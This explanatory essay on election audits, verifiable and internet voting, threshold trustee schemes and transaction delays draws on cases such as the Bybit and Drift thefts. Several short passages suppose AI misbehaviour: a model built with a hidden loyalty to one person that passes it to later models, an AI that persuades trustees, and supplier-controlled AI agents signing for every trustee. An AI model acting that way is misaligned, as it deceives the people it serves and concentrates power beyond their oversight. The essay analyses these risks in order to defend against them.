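But the auditors also have to match each ballot to its record, and that is often the slow part. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2024) explain in *Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits* that polling-place scanners typically protect secrecy by not preserving the order of the ballots, so officials have to rescan the ballots on other equipment that links each one to a record. In a Rhode Island trial, this preparation took about six times as long as the audit itself, and in Connecticut it made up 99% of the time spent.

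Fuller and colleagues propose making records only for the batches of ballots from which the auditors draw. For a race in Florida with a 1% margin, officials would need to produce about 22% of the records. Connecticut has far fewer batches and would still need 78%. Publishing fewer records also reduces the danger to ballot secrecy described earlier.

The number of ballot cards an audit must check can depend heavily on its method. Stark (2023) reports that Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 cards because it checked whole batches. He estimates that his own method, which checks individual cards using the totals already available, would have needed about 1,300.

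### What the audit depends on

*RLA Methods* (2020), by Verified Voting, which campaigns for auditable elections, lists what every risk-limiting audit requires. Voters must mark paper ballots, and officials must be able to show who has had custody of them since. Officials also need a manifest that lists the ballot containers and how many ballots each holds. The auditors must draw ballots or batches at random, and people must read the paper itself. Auditors who relied on the scanner's images would be trusting the machine they were meant to check, and using an AI system to read the ballots would create a similar problem.

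Custody matters because an audit can only compare the count with the paper ballots that exist that day. Fuller and colleagues assume that nobody has destroyed, added or altered a ballot. If someone replaced 700 of A's ballots in the storeroom with ballots for B, even a perfect audit would lead officials to declare the wrong winner. Before the audit starts, officials therefore need seals, logs and a comparison of the number of ballots with the number of people who voted.

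An attacker who knew which ballots the auditors would draw could tamper only with the others. *Trustworthy Evidence-Based Elections*, Benaloh, Rønne and Volkamer's report on a 2025 meeting of election experts, describes the usual solution. Officials roll dice in public and enter the numbers into a program that selects the ballots. If the program is also public, anyone can repeat the selection. Officials must publish the totals and the manifest before rolling the dice, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the sample.

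Finally, the auditors need the power to change the result. If officials certify the winner first, or if the law doesn't let a hand count replace the machine count, the audit can expose an error but not correct it. In the 2024 federal survey, 17 states and territories reported a risk-limiting audit, but fewer require one by law, including Colorado, Georgia, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia. Some others let officials choose this method or have only tried it out.

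### Voters who don't read the printout

A paper ballot is good evidence only if it shows what the voter wanted. It normally does when she marks it with a pen, but if a ballot-marking device prints it, she has to read the printout to be sure.

In 2020 Matthew Bernhard, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment that tested whether voters check their printed ballots. They set up a realistic polling place with real voting machines, modified to print one wrong choice on every ballot, and 241 people voted. Without prompting, only 40% of participants reviewed their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. More people reported the error when poll workers told them to check the printout, or when they had a written list of their choices to compare it with. The researchers doubted that even these improvements would be enough in a close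 election.

Participants had less at stake than real voters, who might be quicker to notice a wrong choice for president but might be no more careful about a county sheriff.

At that reporting rate, the attacker can easily change the result in the example county if everyone there votes on such devices. He programs them to switch 644 votes from A to B. About 43 voters complain and get a new ballot. The other 601 don't, so their votes count for B, who wins by two. Officials have 43 complaints from 100,000 voters and can't tell whether the machine made a mistake or the voter touched the wrong name. The audit then confirms B's win because the paper ballots contain the changed votes.

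In 2006 Rivest and Wack classed these devices as strongly software-independent, but warned that if checking is too difficult, voters quickly become dependent on the software. The Michigan experiment suggests that this happens even when voters only have to read a sheet of paper. Counties can reduce the danger by giving most voters pens and keeping the devices for people who need them, such as blind voters. Rivest and Wack note that a blind voter may need software to read her printout back to her, so she has less protection than others.

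### Elections that voters can check themselves

End-to-end verifiable voting replaces or supplements the paper trail with encrypted records that anyone can inspect. It offers the two checks described earlier: whether the system collected a voter's ballot and whether the outcome matches the collected ballots. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (Gat, 2026) lists a third check, whether the encrypted ballot contains the choice the voter made.

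People can check the outcome while the ballots stay secret, because some kinds of encryption let them add up votes without decrypting them. Keeler and Smyth illustrate this with very small numbers. In a version of their example, one "yes" vote becomes the pair (10, 7) and another becomes (20, 11). The pairs differ because the voting device mixes in a fresh random number each time. Anyone can multiply the matching numbers in the pairs and keep the remainders after dividing by 23. Since 10 × 20 = 200 leaves 16, and 7 × 11 = 77 leaves 8, the result is (16, 8). Whoever holds the secret key can decrypt this pair to find the total, two "yes" votes, and prove that the total is right without decrypting either ballot. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

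It is harder to check that a ballot contains the right choice. The voter can't read her encrypted ballot, and if her phone could prove to her what it contained, she could show the proof to a vote buyer. A common answer is the Benaloh challenge, in which the voter decides whether to cast the ballot or test it after the device has encrypted her vote. If she tests it, the device must reveal how it encrypted the vote so that she can check it. The tested ballot no longer counts, and she starts again. Because the device must encrypt the vote before she chooses, it risks being caught every time it changes one.

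These systems can be useful at a polling place, where paper ballots can back them up. When people vote over the internet, the systems have to work without paper, on whatever phone the voter owns.

### The dispute over internet voting

In November 2025 the Mobile Voting Foundation, set up by the investor Bradley Tusk, announced VoteSecure, a set of free software components for verifiable voting by phone. The foundation claimed that secure mobile voting was "within reach", which Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025) disputed the following month. In January, 21 computer scientists, including Rivest, Stark, Halderman and Bruce Schneier, signed a broader warning, Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026).

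The signers worry most that malware on voters' phones, or an intruder on the server, could change a very large number of votes at once from anywhere in the world. Large-scale fraud with paper ballots, by contrast, takes many people, who usually get caught. The signers accept that verification can reveal cheating, but they expect very few voters to take the extra steps. They also point out that the program a voter uses for checking could be infected too.

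Even successful checks may not help. Suppose malware in the example county tries to change 650 of A's votes, and 2% of voters test their ballots. About 13 of the 650 voters will see that their phone encrypted a vote for B. None can prove that she chose A, since a voter who wanted to disrupt the election could make the same complaint. The other 637 altered votes are enough to make B the winner. Officials can't cancel an election over 13 unproven complaints, and they have no paper ballots to count instead. The ballot-marking devices have the same problem, but here one attacker can reach every phone over the internet.

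The signers also describe flaws in VoteSecure. It lets a voter check a ballot and then cast that same ballot, which is more natural than the Benaloh challenge. But a voter who runs the check on her own computer can extract data that proves how she voted, so a buyer could automate vote buying. Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira also found a way to steal votes with a clash attack. In such an attack, the system leads several voters to check the same recorded ballot, each believing it is her own, and can then replace the ballots nobody is checking.

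VoteSecure's developers answer some of this in *An open engine for checking ballots* (Kiniry and Zimmerman). They say they have corrected three flaws that outside researchers found, and that nobody has used VoteSecure in a public election. They compare it to a car's engine because a manufacturer would still have to build the rest of the voting system, including the procedure for handling failed checks. They acknowledge that its protection depends on voters choosing to check their ballots.

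The two sides agree on much of how the system behaves, but they compare it with different alternatives. Kiniry and Zimmerman point out that some American soldiers and citizens abroad already return their ballots by email or fax, which give them no such checks. VoteSecure could well be an improvement on email. The signers compare it with paper ballots at a well-run polling place, and on that comparison they have the better argument, because nobody has solved the problem of voters who catch the system cheating but can't prove it. Estonia has used internet voting since 2005, and Switzerland has held more than 300 federal trials. One signer told a reader that Estonia's system relies on national identity cards, which the United States doesn't have, and still doesn't protect against malware on the voter's computer.

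Switzerland's experience is also a reason for caution about designs that appear secure. Véronique Cortier, a French computer scientist, and two colleagues examined CHVote, a leading Swiss voting protocol. According to Benaloh and colleagues, Cortier's team found that a single dishonest online component could break both ballot secrecy and the voter's ability to check her vote, contrary to the designers' claims.

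Some of these weaknesses may be fixable. Peter Ryan, a cryptographer, argues in the same report that a voter could safely cast a ballot she has checked if the system re-encrypted it before publishing it. Private associations may accept more risk than a state should, as long as they don't use the vote to release large sums of money.

### Reviewing and certifying the software

Experts can examine the program as well as the count, but a clean report doesn't prove that no flaws remain. Rivest and Wack consider it either impossible or extremely expensive to find every error in a large program, and note that swapping two characters can create a vulnerability.

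Certification has the same limit. A laboratory tests one version against a list of requirements, and officials can then check that their machines run that version. If the certified version has a flaw, every machine that passes this check has it too. Rivest and Wack suggest that makers of systems without independent evidence should have to supply a mathematical proof that the software is correct. Such a proof would still cover only the behaviour included in the specification.

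Two separate reviews can help estimate how many flaws remain. In the earlier example, each review found 60 flaws, 36 of them in common. A standard estimate of the total is 60 × 60 / 36, or 100, so about 16 remain that neither found. This assumes that the reviewers search independently. If they use the same AI model, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If both found the same 60 flaws, the estimated total would be 60, with none left to find.

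This uncertainty is tolerable for a county with good paper ballots, but not for an organisation whose smart contract pays out as soon as enough members have voted, because that organisation has no second record to check before the money leaves. A five-member board can easily audit its count by having the secretary read out each member's vote for that member to confirm. The board would benefit more from the independent check of each transaction described earlier.

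### Attacks that leave the ballots genuine

A count audit tests whether the announced winner got the most votes on the ballots. In the earlier example of the fake recording, auditors who compared ballots with their records would expect to check about 3,300 ballots, and would correctly confirm B's 200-vote win. They would get the same result if a coercer, rather than the recording, had made the 700 voters switch, because a ballot marked under threat looks like any other.

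They also can't draw a ballot that nobody cast. If an intruder deletes 1,500 of A's supporters from the voter roll and most of them go home, the remaining ballots will still match the list of people who voted. End-to-end verifiable voting doesn't help either because, as Gat notes, it doesn't address who is eligible to vote.

Officials can audit the voter roll separately. They would need to do this before the election, because a later audit would come too late for people who had already gone home without voting. They could draw 300 names at random from everyone removed that year and try to confirm the reason for each removal, such as a death certificate or a new address. If 1% of all removals were wrong, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in the sample. They should also keep dated copies of the roll where an intruder in the main system can't reach them, so that they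 can spot changes no employee made.

### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor who works for a separate organisation may still not be independent of the officials who ran the election. If they choose her, pay her and can end her contract, she has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. She also depends on them if they decide which records she sees or whether she may publish. The firm that examined Puerto Rico's machines, for example, had to stop when the government told it to.

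A good audit method reduces how much anyone has to trust the auditor. Fuller and colleagues analyse audits as a contest in which the attacker controls everything, including the electronic records and access to the ballots, except the auditor's own procedure. Their guarantee still holds, provided nobody has tampered with the paper. They also require that outside observers can confirm that the auditors followed the procedure. If both parties watch the dice rolls, see each ballot and calculate *T* themselves, a biased auditor has little opportunity to cheat.

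Reviewing code is different because few observers can tell whether the reviewer did it well, so it matters more who pays her and whether she has worked for the manufacturer. Her tools also matter, because an auditor who uses the AI model that wrote the software, or that summarised the proposal for the board, may repeat its mistakes even if she is honest.

### Will people believe the audit?

Even a flawless audit may not persuade the losing side, partly because its logic is unfamiliar. Benaloh and colleagues mention that in Kenya's 2017 election, 200 ballots from the whole country would have been enough for 99.9% confidence. A voter who hears that officials checked only 200 ballots out of millions may well suspect the officials of hiding something.

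Cryptographic proofs are even harder to explain. In research that Gat cites, election experts worried that voters would see a "black box" and be told to trust the mathematics. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, which effectively excludes most voting systems that rely on such proofs there. Gat proposes a design that voters could check without any software. A machine like those used for lotteries gives each voter a random number. Officials later publish that number next to her vote, in lists short enough to count by hand. Gat accepts that this design protects voters less well against coercion.

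Jennifer Morrell, an election-audit specialist at the University of Minnesota, reports in Benaloh and colleagues that visual summaries of how an audit works significantly raised voters' confidence, especially among independents. However, the summary of her talk omits the size of the effect and whether the voters had first seen false claims of fraud. For committed supporters, their leader's reaction probably matters more than any audit, as seems to have happened with the sabotage rumours after the 2026 midterms.

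Suppose an AI-generated video falsely shows workers at a named polling place feeding the same stack of ballots through a scanner twice. A statistical audit of the whole county is good evidence that the right candidate won, but people who have seen the video will want to know whether that stack was counted twice. Officials can answer that question better by opening the polling place's boxes in front of both parties and comparing the number of ballots with the number of votes the scanner reported. This check doesn't replace the audit, because officials didn't choose the boxes at random.

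An attacker can produce hundreds of videos, too many for them to check this way. A county could decide before the election that each party may name, say, five polling places for such a check after the vote, so the parties would have to choose which accusations they took seriously.

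## Dividing power among several trustees

An audit can detect a miscount, but only after it has happened. An organisation can also try to prevent abuse by dividing a power among n trustees under a k-of-n threshold rule, so that an attacker has to capture at least k of them. Organisations mostly use this rule for decrypting votes and for authorising actions such as payments.

An attacker who controls enough shares of a decryption key can read individual votes. If the system publishes the proofs described in the last section, he can't change the total unnoticed, but nobody may ever learn that he has read the ballots. He can even read them years later if the trustees never destroyed their keys. Misusing signatures to steal money is much easier to notice, because the money is missing afterwards.

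### How to split a secret

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret number, using the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of five trustees must be able to recover it. The organiser picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. Trustee 1 gets the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 11, trustee 2 gets 15, trustee 3 gets 19, and so on. Trustees 1 and 3 together can see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so its height at *x* = 0 is 7. Trustee 1 alone has only one point, and a line through it could have any height at *x* = 0. Real systems keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, so the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret. To require three trustees, the organiser uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

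The organiser who drew the line still knows the secret. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe how voting systems avoid this. Each trustee creates her own secret and publishes a matching public number. Software combines the public numbers into one key for encrypting votes. The secret that would decrypt the votes is the sum of the trustees' secrets, but nobody computes that sum, because each trustee does her part of the decryption separately. This simple version needs every trustee to take part. In the threshold version, each trustee also splits her secret among the others, so that any k of them can decrypt the votes.

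The trustees also have to check one another's contributions. If two of three are dishonest, one of them can wait to see the others' public numbers and choose his own to cancel them out. He then knows the whole secret, and the honest trustee sees nothing wrong. Benaloh and colleagues found that a protocol published in 2013 allowed this attack. Belenios, a voting system whose documentation relies on that protocol, was not vulnerable because it also requires each trustee to prove that she knows her final share.

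Signatures don't need any of this, because each trustee can have a complete key of her own.

### The chance of capture

Suppose each of five trustees independently has a 10% chance of falling under an attacker's control, whether through deception, threats, bribery or a hacked device. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker succeeds if three, four or all five fall:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or 0.86%

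The 10 at the start is the number of ways to choose three of the five trustees. The same calculation for a 2-of-5 rule, which Drift used, gives 8.1%. That is hardly better than trusting one person, because the attacker can try five people and needs only two.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt on a trustee has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *m* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*m*.

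| Attempts on each trustee | Chance that a given trustee falls | Chance that a 3-of-5 rule falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.86% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 77% |

The table's figures apply when no trustee who spots an attempt warns the others and the attacker keeps whatever he has taken. Trustees can change both conditions by reporting every suspicious approach to one another and refreshing their shares. In the earlier example, they would refresh by adding a second line that passes through zero, such as *y* = 2*x*. The secret is still 7, but trustee 1 now holds 13 and trustee 3 holds 25. A thief who combines trustee 1's old share with trustee 3's new one gets 4 instead of 7. If the trustees refresh after every round of attempts, the attacker has to capture three of them in the same round, and his chance of success over ten rounds falls from 77% to about 8%. Refreshing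 doesn't help against a bribed trustee, because she gets a new share like everyone else.

### When a key goes missing

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society for cryptographers, held its election with Helios, an online voting system. Three members of the election committee each held a key, and decryption required all three. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his. The encrypted votes were intact, but nobody could count them, so the association had to annul the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, it had considered collusion a much greater risk than losing access to the votes. Yung resigned, as Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports, and the association held the election again.

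The new election used a 2-of-3 rule. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing her key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 5.9% of the time (1 − 0.98³), and a 2-of-3 rule fails only 0.12% of the time. But a 2-of-3 rule lets any two trustees read the votes together, as readers pointed out in the comments on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). One of them recommended a 3-of-5 rule instead. The table compares the options, assuming the same 10% chance of capture and 2% chance of loss per trustee.

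| Rule | An attacker gets enough shares | Too many keys are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | under 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |

Backup copies of keys can reduce the number of trustees needed to decrypt the votes without anyone noticing. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees around a table who each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys, so the 3-of-3 rule has become a 2-of-3 rule. If the organiser keeps a copy of every key, the organiser can decrypt the votes alone. Even an organiser with no wish to read anyone's vote is tempted to do this, because if a lost key makes the votes impossible to count, the public will blame the organiser rather than the volunteer who lost it.

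Backup copies can also fail together. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes that citizens living abroad and voters with disabilities had cast in a national referendum. The canton had the code it needed on three USB sticks, and none of them worked. If each had a 2% chance of failing independently, all three would fail about eight times in a million, so the failures probably had a common cause. One security expert suspected a mistake in the canton's offices, perhaps a forgotten expiry date, according to SRF's *E-Voting-Panne*. Prosecutors opened a case on suspicion of electoral fraud. Watson's *Nach Panne* (2026) reports that the lost votes did not change the result, but the canton suspended online voting until the end of the year. It had planned to offer online voting to 30% of voters that summer.

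### One false screen

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an event that captures all five trustees at once, such as a corrupted update to the program they all use. The chance that a 3-of-5 rule falls is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856 = 0.0284, or about 2.8%

This is more than three times the earlier 0.86%, and most of it comes from the common cause. Raising the threshold to four lowers it only to about 2.05%, and even a 5-of-5 rule can't lower it below 2%. The 2% is an assumption, and an organisation will rarely know its own figure.

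The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025 shows how such a failure happens. Several people had to approve any transfer from the exchange's offline store of ether. They reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. Hackers compromised the computer of one of Safe's developers and changed the page so that it worked normally for other customers but showed Bybit's signers a routine transfer. But the transaction they approved gave control of the store to the hackers, who took about $1.5 billion. The signers kept their keys on separate hardware devices, but those devices didn't display the transaction in a way that made the change clear. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

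More signers would hardly have helped if they had all looked at the same page. One signer who decoded the transaction with different software on a different computer could have stopped the theft by refusing to sign, if the others needed her signature to reach the threshold. Otherwise, she would have had to warn them before they signed.

### What trustees should not have in common

Software is only one of the things that trustees can share.

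| Shared by the trustees | How one attack can reach them all |
|---|---|
| Software | A false display misleads everyone who relies on it |
| Devices | A flaw in one model exposes every key |
| Employer | One manager can pressure or dismiss them all |
| Country | One government can order them all to sign, or to stop signing |
| Interests | One bribe or promise appeals to them all |
| Information sources | One forged memo convinces them all |
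| AI adviser | One tampered model slants every summary they read |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, trustees can have some weaknesses in common, as long as no three share the same one. They therefore need at least three different software programs, because with only two, at least three trustees would use the same one. Such a group can also keep working if one program breaks down, because at most two trustees lose access.

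AI advisers can be less independent than they appear. Two products with different names may run on the same model, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. It also warns that a developer could build a model with a hidden loyalty to one person, and that the model could pass this loyalty on to later models it helps create. If that happened inside one company, several of its products could share the same hidden loyalty. A trustee who reads the original documents without AI is a useful safeguard, though she may miss things that a good model would catch.

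Switzerland's federal rules for online voting divide the sensitive work among separate computers, called control components, and require the system to protect the votes as long as one component in a group is trustworthy. Benaloh and colleagues report that Swiss Post, which supplies the system, keeps four keys on four such components, which run Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Windows. The first three are versions of Linux, so one flaw in the Linux core could affect all three, but an attacker would still need the fourth key. The cantons hold further keys on offline laptops.

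The people who run the four components are less separate than the machines. They work in several expert teams, but all the teams seem to be under Swiss Post's authority, so one employer could direct them all. The cantons' keys may provide more independence, depending on how much of the cantons' software and equipment also comes from Swiss Post.

If trustees use different programs, somebody has to maintain each one, and a small charity may be safer with one system that its trustees understand than with three they don't. It can still ask one trustee to check large payments on her own device.

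### Do trustees know what they are approving?

Benaloh and colleagues argue that most election trustees provide much less protection than the mathematics implies. In theory, each trustee brings her own device and software, checks what she is decrypting, and refuses to proceed if something is wrong. In practice, the organisers usually supply the equipment and tell her which buttons to press. Software that secretly copied her key could still show her the screens she expected. She would probably also fail to notice if the organiser added a request to decrypt one person's ballot.

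Franklin County, Idaho, tried a verifiable voting system in the 2022 general election. The trustees were ordinary citizens who operated devices with the software already installed. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives containing copies of the keys. In principle, the administrator could have used those copies without any of the trustees. The danger was smaller than in a national election because only 113 ballots were cast and the encrypted records had a much weaker link to voters' names than in online voting.

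UCLouvain, a Belgian university, did better by giving its trustees laptops with no hard drives or network connections. It started the laptops from CDs that it later destroyed, and used a program short enough for experts to read during the meeting. The trustees kept control of their keys, but they needed outside experts to tell them the procedure was sound, and they all used software that apparently came from the same source.

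As an alternative, Benaloh and colleagues propose giving the keys to secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer that run a known program and produce signed statements of what they did. Several enclaves, ideally from different manufacturers, would hold shares of the keys under a threshold rule. They would refresh the shares regularly, log every decryption and erase the keys after the election. The organiser would have to publish the signed statements so anyone could check that the enclaves had decrypted only what the count required.

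The proposed enclaves replace trust in a few volunteers with trust in hardware that outside experts can test. That may well be an improvement on Franklin County's arrangement, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. The enclaves also decrypt whatever the organiser submits, whereas a human trustee who understands her task can refuse. Only the log reveals misuse, so observers would discover it after someone had already read the votes.

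For payments, the main reason to have trustees is that they can refuse. An enclave can keep a key from being copied and enforce a fixed spending limit, but it can't detect a foolish or dishonest proposal to sell a building. An organisation could use hardware to protect the keys and trustees to judge the proposals, as long as each trustee has an independent description of what she is approving.

### A persuader that could win over everyone

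An AI that could persuade almost anyone could cause several trustees to fail together, even if their devices and employers differed. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, makes a related argument about an AI that is far more capable than people and holds limited authority over them. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but a legislature can still question its leaders and replace them, so one weak check doesn't disable the others. All these checks depend on people being able to judge the bank's performance. If people can't judge an AI's performance, Rost argues, the checks on it fail together.

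Rost writes about an AI with a role in government, not an attacker who persuades trustees, but the arithmetic is similar. If an AI had a 90% chance of winning over each trustee, it would defeat a 3-of-5 rule 99.1% of the time and a 5-of-5 rule 59% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the attacker has such an AI, and that otherwise each trustee has the usual 10% chance of being compromised. The 3-of-5 rule is then defeated about 5.8% of the time. Treating the trustees as independent, each with the average risk of 14%, would give an estimate of only 2.2%.

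The evidence so far doesn't suggest that current systems come close to 90%. Even the AI that beat champion debaters moved its listeners by only about 13 points out of 100, and those listeners, unlike trustees, had no duty to check anything and no colleagues to consult. But nobody has tested a much stronger system on people who control real money, so the figure could rise without much warning.

Trustees can also limit what is open to argument. If one trustee's only job is to confirm that the recipient is on an approved list and the sum is below a limit, she doesn't have to hear the case for the payment or speak to the person who requested it. Somebody still has to decide who goes on the list, and a persuasive AI would target that decision. The objection is therefore most serious for open-ended questions, such as whether to merge with another organisation, where trustees have to weigh arguments.

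Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AI systems that check one another, and would have to be limited to areas where people can judge the results. Trustees could similarly consult a second AI that the attacker doesn't control, but this helps only if it is about as capable as the attacker's.

### Who appoints the trustees

If one person chooses all five trustees, an attacker can concentrate on that person, even if the trustees use different software and live in different countries. *Trust assumptions in voting systems* (Krips, Snetkov and colleagues, 2023) points out that election organisers can influence how others audit an election. An organiser who picks the trustees has a similar advantage.

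Under a 3-of-5 rule, no single person or group should therefore appoint more than two trustees. In a charity, the members might elect two trustees, the staff one, and two outside organisations one each. The appointers also have to decide what sort of people to choose. Benaloh and colleagues note that members of the public often lack the necessary expertise, while choosing only experts may make voters suspicious. The group could include both, if the experts explain what they are checking and the others feel free to hold up the process until they understand it.

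Trustees who start out independent may not stay independent. If one seat falls vacant each year and the chair fills it, after three years the chair's appointees can act on their own, although nobody has deceived or threatened anyone. Two trustees may also take jobs at the same company, or all five may gradually move to the same popular wallet or chatbot. An organisation should check at least once a year what its trustees have come to have in common. When a trustee leaves, the others should refresh their key shares so that hers no longer works, or remove her signing key from the list.

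The rule for changing trustees matters as much as the rule for acting. If any three of the five trustees can expel the other two, or lower the number of approvals needed to act, an attacker who controls three for a single day can make that control permanent. Such changes should need approval from outside the group, for instance from the organisation's members.

AI could also make the division of power a formality. Forethought argues that even dictators need many people to cooperate, which spreads power through society. AI systems that replaced those people and obeyed a single leader would remove that need. On a smaller scale, five trustees might each let an AI agent approve routine transactions. If one supplier provided all the agents, whoever controlled its system could sign for all five trustees.

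### Deadlock

A higher threshold makes it harder to act wrongly but easier to prevent any action. Under a k-of-n rule, n − k + 1 trustees can block a decision. Under a 4-of-5 rule, that is two trustees, so on the earlier assumptions an attacker has an 8.1% chance of blocking a decision but only a 0.05% chance of forcing one through. Under a 5-of-5 rule, one trustee is enough to block. With five trustees, blocking and acting are equally hard only under a 3-of-5 rule, where each takes three trustees.

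Some systems need more trustees to cooperate than that. Krips and colleagues describe a verifiable voting system used in the Australian state of Victoria, in which part of the record-keeping required more than two-thirds of the trustees. With nine trustees, seven would have to cooperate, so three could stop that part of the record-keeping.

Honest disagreement can also block a decision, especially in groups with an even number of members, such as Michigan's county canvassing boards. An odd number of trustees helps avoid ties only while every seat is filled and everyone votes, so an organisation also needs substitutes chosen and vetted in advance.

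It also has to distinguish a trustee who can't act from one who refuses. A substitute can reasonably replace a trustee who is ill or has lost her key, but replacing one who refuses because she thinks a payment is fraudulent would defeat the purpose of asking her. If the threshold drops automatically when the trustees fail to agree, an attacker who has captured two of five could cause the deadlock himself, by keeping a third offline, and then use the weaker rule.

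## Delays and stages before a decision takes effect

An attacker who has captured enough trustees or won enough votes gains nothing until the decision takes effect. If it takes effect a week after it is made, the people they deceived have a week to find out. Staged activation builds this delay into the rules.

### Forms of staged activation

The simplest form is a fixed delay. Many online organisations keep their money in a smart contract with a timelock, which means an approved transaction is carried out only after a set time. At Drift, the exchange that lost about $285 million in April 2026, token holders vote on a proposal for four days, followed by a two-day cooldown and a two-day hold-up, according to Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing*. Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) recommends timelocks to protect against stolen keys, which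 accounted for an estimated 43.8% of the cryptocurrency taken in hacks in 2024. A thief with enough keys can approve a transfer at once, but a delay gives the money's owners a chance to see the transfer and cancel it.

Elections have a delay too. The weeks between polling day and certification leave time for the canvass, an audit and court cases.

Some constitutions require a second vote by a body with different members. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice in the same words, with a general election in between. Voters who dislike the amendment can replace the members who supported it. An attacker who deceived or bribed some of those members may then have to start again with their successors.

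In a limited trial, a decision applies to only some people or a small sum until it has been shown to work. Swiss federal rules cap online voting at 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the country's, not counting citizens abroad and some voters with disabilities. If a software flaw switched 5% of online votes from one side to the other, the margin would move by 10 percentage points if everyone voted online, but by only one point if a tenth of voters did. One point can still decide a close referendum. A trial also does little against an attacker who behaves well until it ends, as the Drift thieves did for months while posing as customers.

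With automatic expiry, an approval or a power lapses unless someone renews it. Ordinary transactions on Drift's network, for example, expire after 90 seconds. Governments limit emergency powers in the same way. In France, ministers can declare a state of emergency for 12 days, and only parliament can extend it. An organisation can combine expiry with a delay by making each signature lapse quickly and starting the delay once it has collected enough valid ones.

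### How long is long enough?

A delay prevents harm only if someone detects the problem, has the power to stop the decision and does so before time runs out. Suppose detection takes three days on average, and an undetected problem is equally likely to come to light in the next hour however long it has already gone unnoticed. Statisticians call this pattern an exponential distribution. The chance of detection within *d* days is then:

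1 − e^(−*d*/3)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The last column of the table assumes that, once someone detects the problem, there is a 60% chance that a person with the power to stop the decision does so.

| Delay | Chance of detection in time | Chance that someone stops the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 28% | 17% |
| 2 days | 49% | 29% |
| 3 days | 63% | 38% |
| 7 days | 90% | 54% |
| 14 days | 99% | 59% |

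Extending the delay from seven to 14 days adds only five points to the last column. Raising the chance that someone acts from 60% to 90% adds 27 points to the seven-day figure, so an organisation that already waits a week would gain more by settling who can cancel a decision and how to reach them at night than by extending the delay.

Faster detection also helps, because the chance of detection depends on the ratio of the delay to the average detection time. If automatic alerts cut that average from three days to six hours, even a one-day delay gives a 98% chance of detection. The law firm Crowell recommends waiting 24, 48 or 72 hours before carrying out major financial or administrative decisions. Without alerts, assuming detection takes three days on average, those waits give only a 28% to 63% chance of detection.

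People also need time to respond. If it takes a day to gather the trustees who can cancel a payment, a one-day delay leaves no time for detection, and a seven-day delay leaves six days, which gives an 86% chance of detection in time.

The three-day average is only an assumption, and the formula gives too optimistic a result when nobody can see the problem. If all five trustees believe the same forged memo, another week may not help them. An attacker can also time the attack, for instance by getting a decision approved just before a holiday.

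### Drift had no delay

The Drift thieves needed signatures from two of the Security Council's five members, and their transactions took effect without delay once they used those signatures. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the theft from the public ledger and Drift's own timeline. By 23 March, at least two council members had signed transactions that would stay valid indefinitely. Drift reorganised the council on 27 March because a member had changed, and the reorganisation invalidated those signatures. By 30 March, the attackers appeared to have the two approvals needed under the new arrangement.

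At about 16:05 UTC on 1 April, they submitted the transactions and took administrative control. They made the exchange accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, inflated the token's price and raised the withdrawal limits. They then borrowed real assets against the token and took them out in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

BlockSec found that the council's delay was set to zero at the time. TRM Labs, in *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026), blames the reorganisation a few days earlier for removing a delay that would have given someone time to intervene. Blockworks also describes a change to a council with no delay, but dates it to 26 March.

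According to c4lvin's *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), Drift's first public warning came about two hours after the attack began. The exchange stopped at 18:31 UTC. A 24-hour delay would have left plenty of time to react at that speed, but people notice missing money much more easily than a pending change of administrator. Accounts set up to hold the indefinite approvals had been visible on the public ledger since 23 March, but apparently nobody recognised them as a warning.

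The reorganisation invalidated the first signatures, as expiry would have, so the attackers had to deceive signers again. They apparently managed that within three days. If signatures had expired after 90 seconds, the attack would have been much harder, because the attackers would have had to get both signatures almost simultaneously. They might still have done it by asking both members to sign during the same routine maintenance.

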